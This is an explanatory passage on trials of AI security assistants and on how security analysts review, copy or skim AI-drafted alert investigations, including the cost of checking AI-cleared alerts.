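*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports on trials that randomly gave some IT administrators access to Copilot for tasks such as troubleshooting sign-ins. Those with Copilot were 34.5 per cent more accurate and took 29.8 per cent less time per task. Their written answers contained about two and a half times as many relevant facts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tests an agent that helps administrators manage rules about who can log in. Among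 162 administrators, those with the agent were 48 per cent more accurate and took 43 per cent less time.

Neither trial involved SOC analysts judging alerts. An average improvement also doesn't show what people did when the assistant was wrong. Bono tested that in the phishing trial by planting mistakes.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) examines live operations and finds that, three months after adopting Copilot, organisations resolved incidents 30 per cent faster than a comparison group. The first two months showed no clear difference, and the third month's result was only just statistically significant. Based on its standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 51 per cent. The organisations weren't randomly assigned, so those that adopted Copilot may have been improving in other ways. Faster resolution also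 doesn't mean that analysts reached the right conclusion.

### When the AI investigates first

An analyst who reviews an AI's investigation of an alert starts with the AI's answer and whatever evidence it collected, instead of choosing which questions to ask. The most important evidence may therefore be missing from the screen.

Reviewers don't seem to question the assistant's drafts much. At the university, analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and on 35 they filed its text word for word. The drafts may simply have been good, but a copied report looks the same whether the analyst checked every entry or none, so a manager can't tell from the finished ticket how well it was reviewed. Analysts also removed the assistant's expressions of doubt from 26 reports, so the next reader gets a more certain account than the AI gave.

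Human review may become more superficial over time. A manager in Thurner's study predicted that people would skip the review once because the AI had been working well, then "skip it again and again". The university's assistant was an unofficial tool that analysts used at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues think this encouraged caution. They note that trust could change if a SOC formally approved such a system.

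Careful review also takes a lot of time. Suppose an AI clears 1,000 alerts a week, of which two are real attacks, and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing every alert would take about 83 hours a week. If reviewers caught 54 per cent of the wrongly cleared attacks, as Microsoft's analysts did, they would catch about one attack a week. Reviewing a random tenth of the alerts would take about eight hours a week, but reviewers would catch an attack only about once every nine weeks. This sample could help a SOC estimate how often its AI is wrong, but it would stop very few intruders.

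Experience matters more when the job is to find mistakes in an account the analyst didn't write. Some of Thurner's participants believed that only experts could reliably spot a language model's errors, although others thought junior staff would benefit most from using one. The university gave its assistant only to experienced analysts. In Hahn's study, a new recruit began investigations with the AI's report and recommended it for training other newcomers. Starting from the report may help recruits learn what to look for, but those who always do so get little practice at noticing what it left out.

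A reviewer can reduce this problem by reading the evidence before the conclusion. For the clerk's alert, the reviewer would check whether entry 4471 concerns the right account and destination, then list what would have to be true for the alert to be harmless. One such condition is that the company controls the outside storage account, and the reviewer would see from the investigation record that the AI had never checked this.
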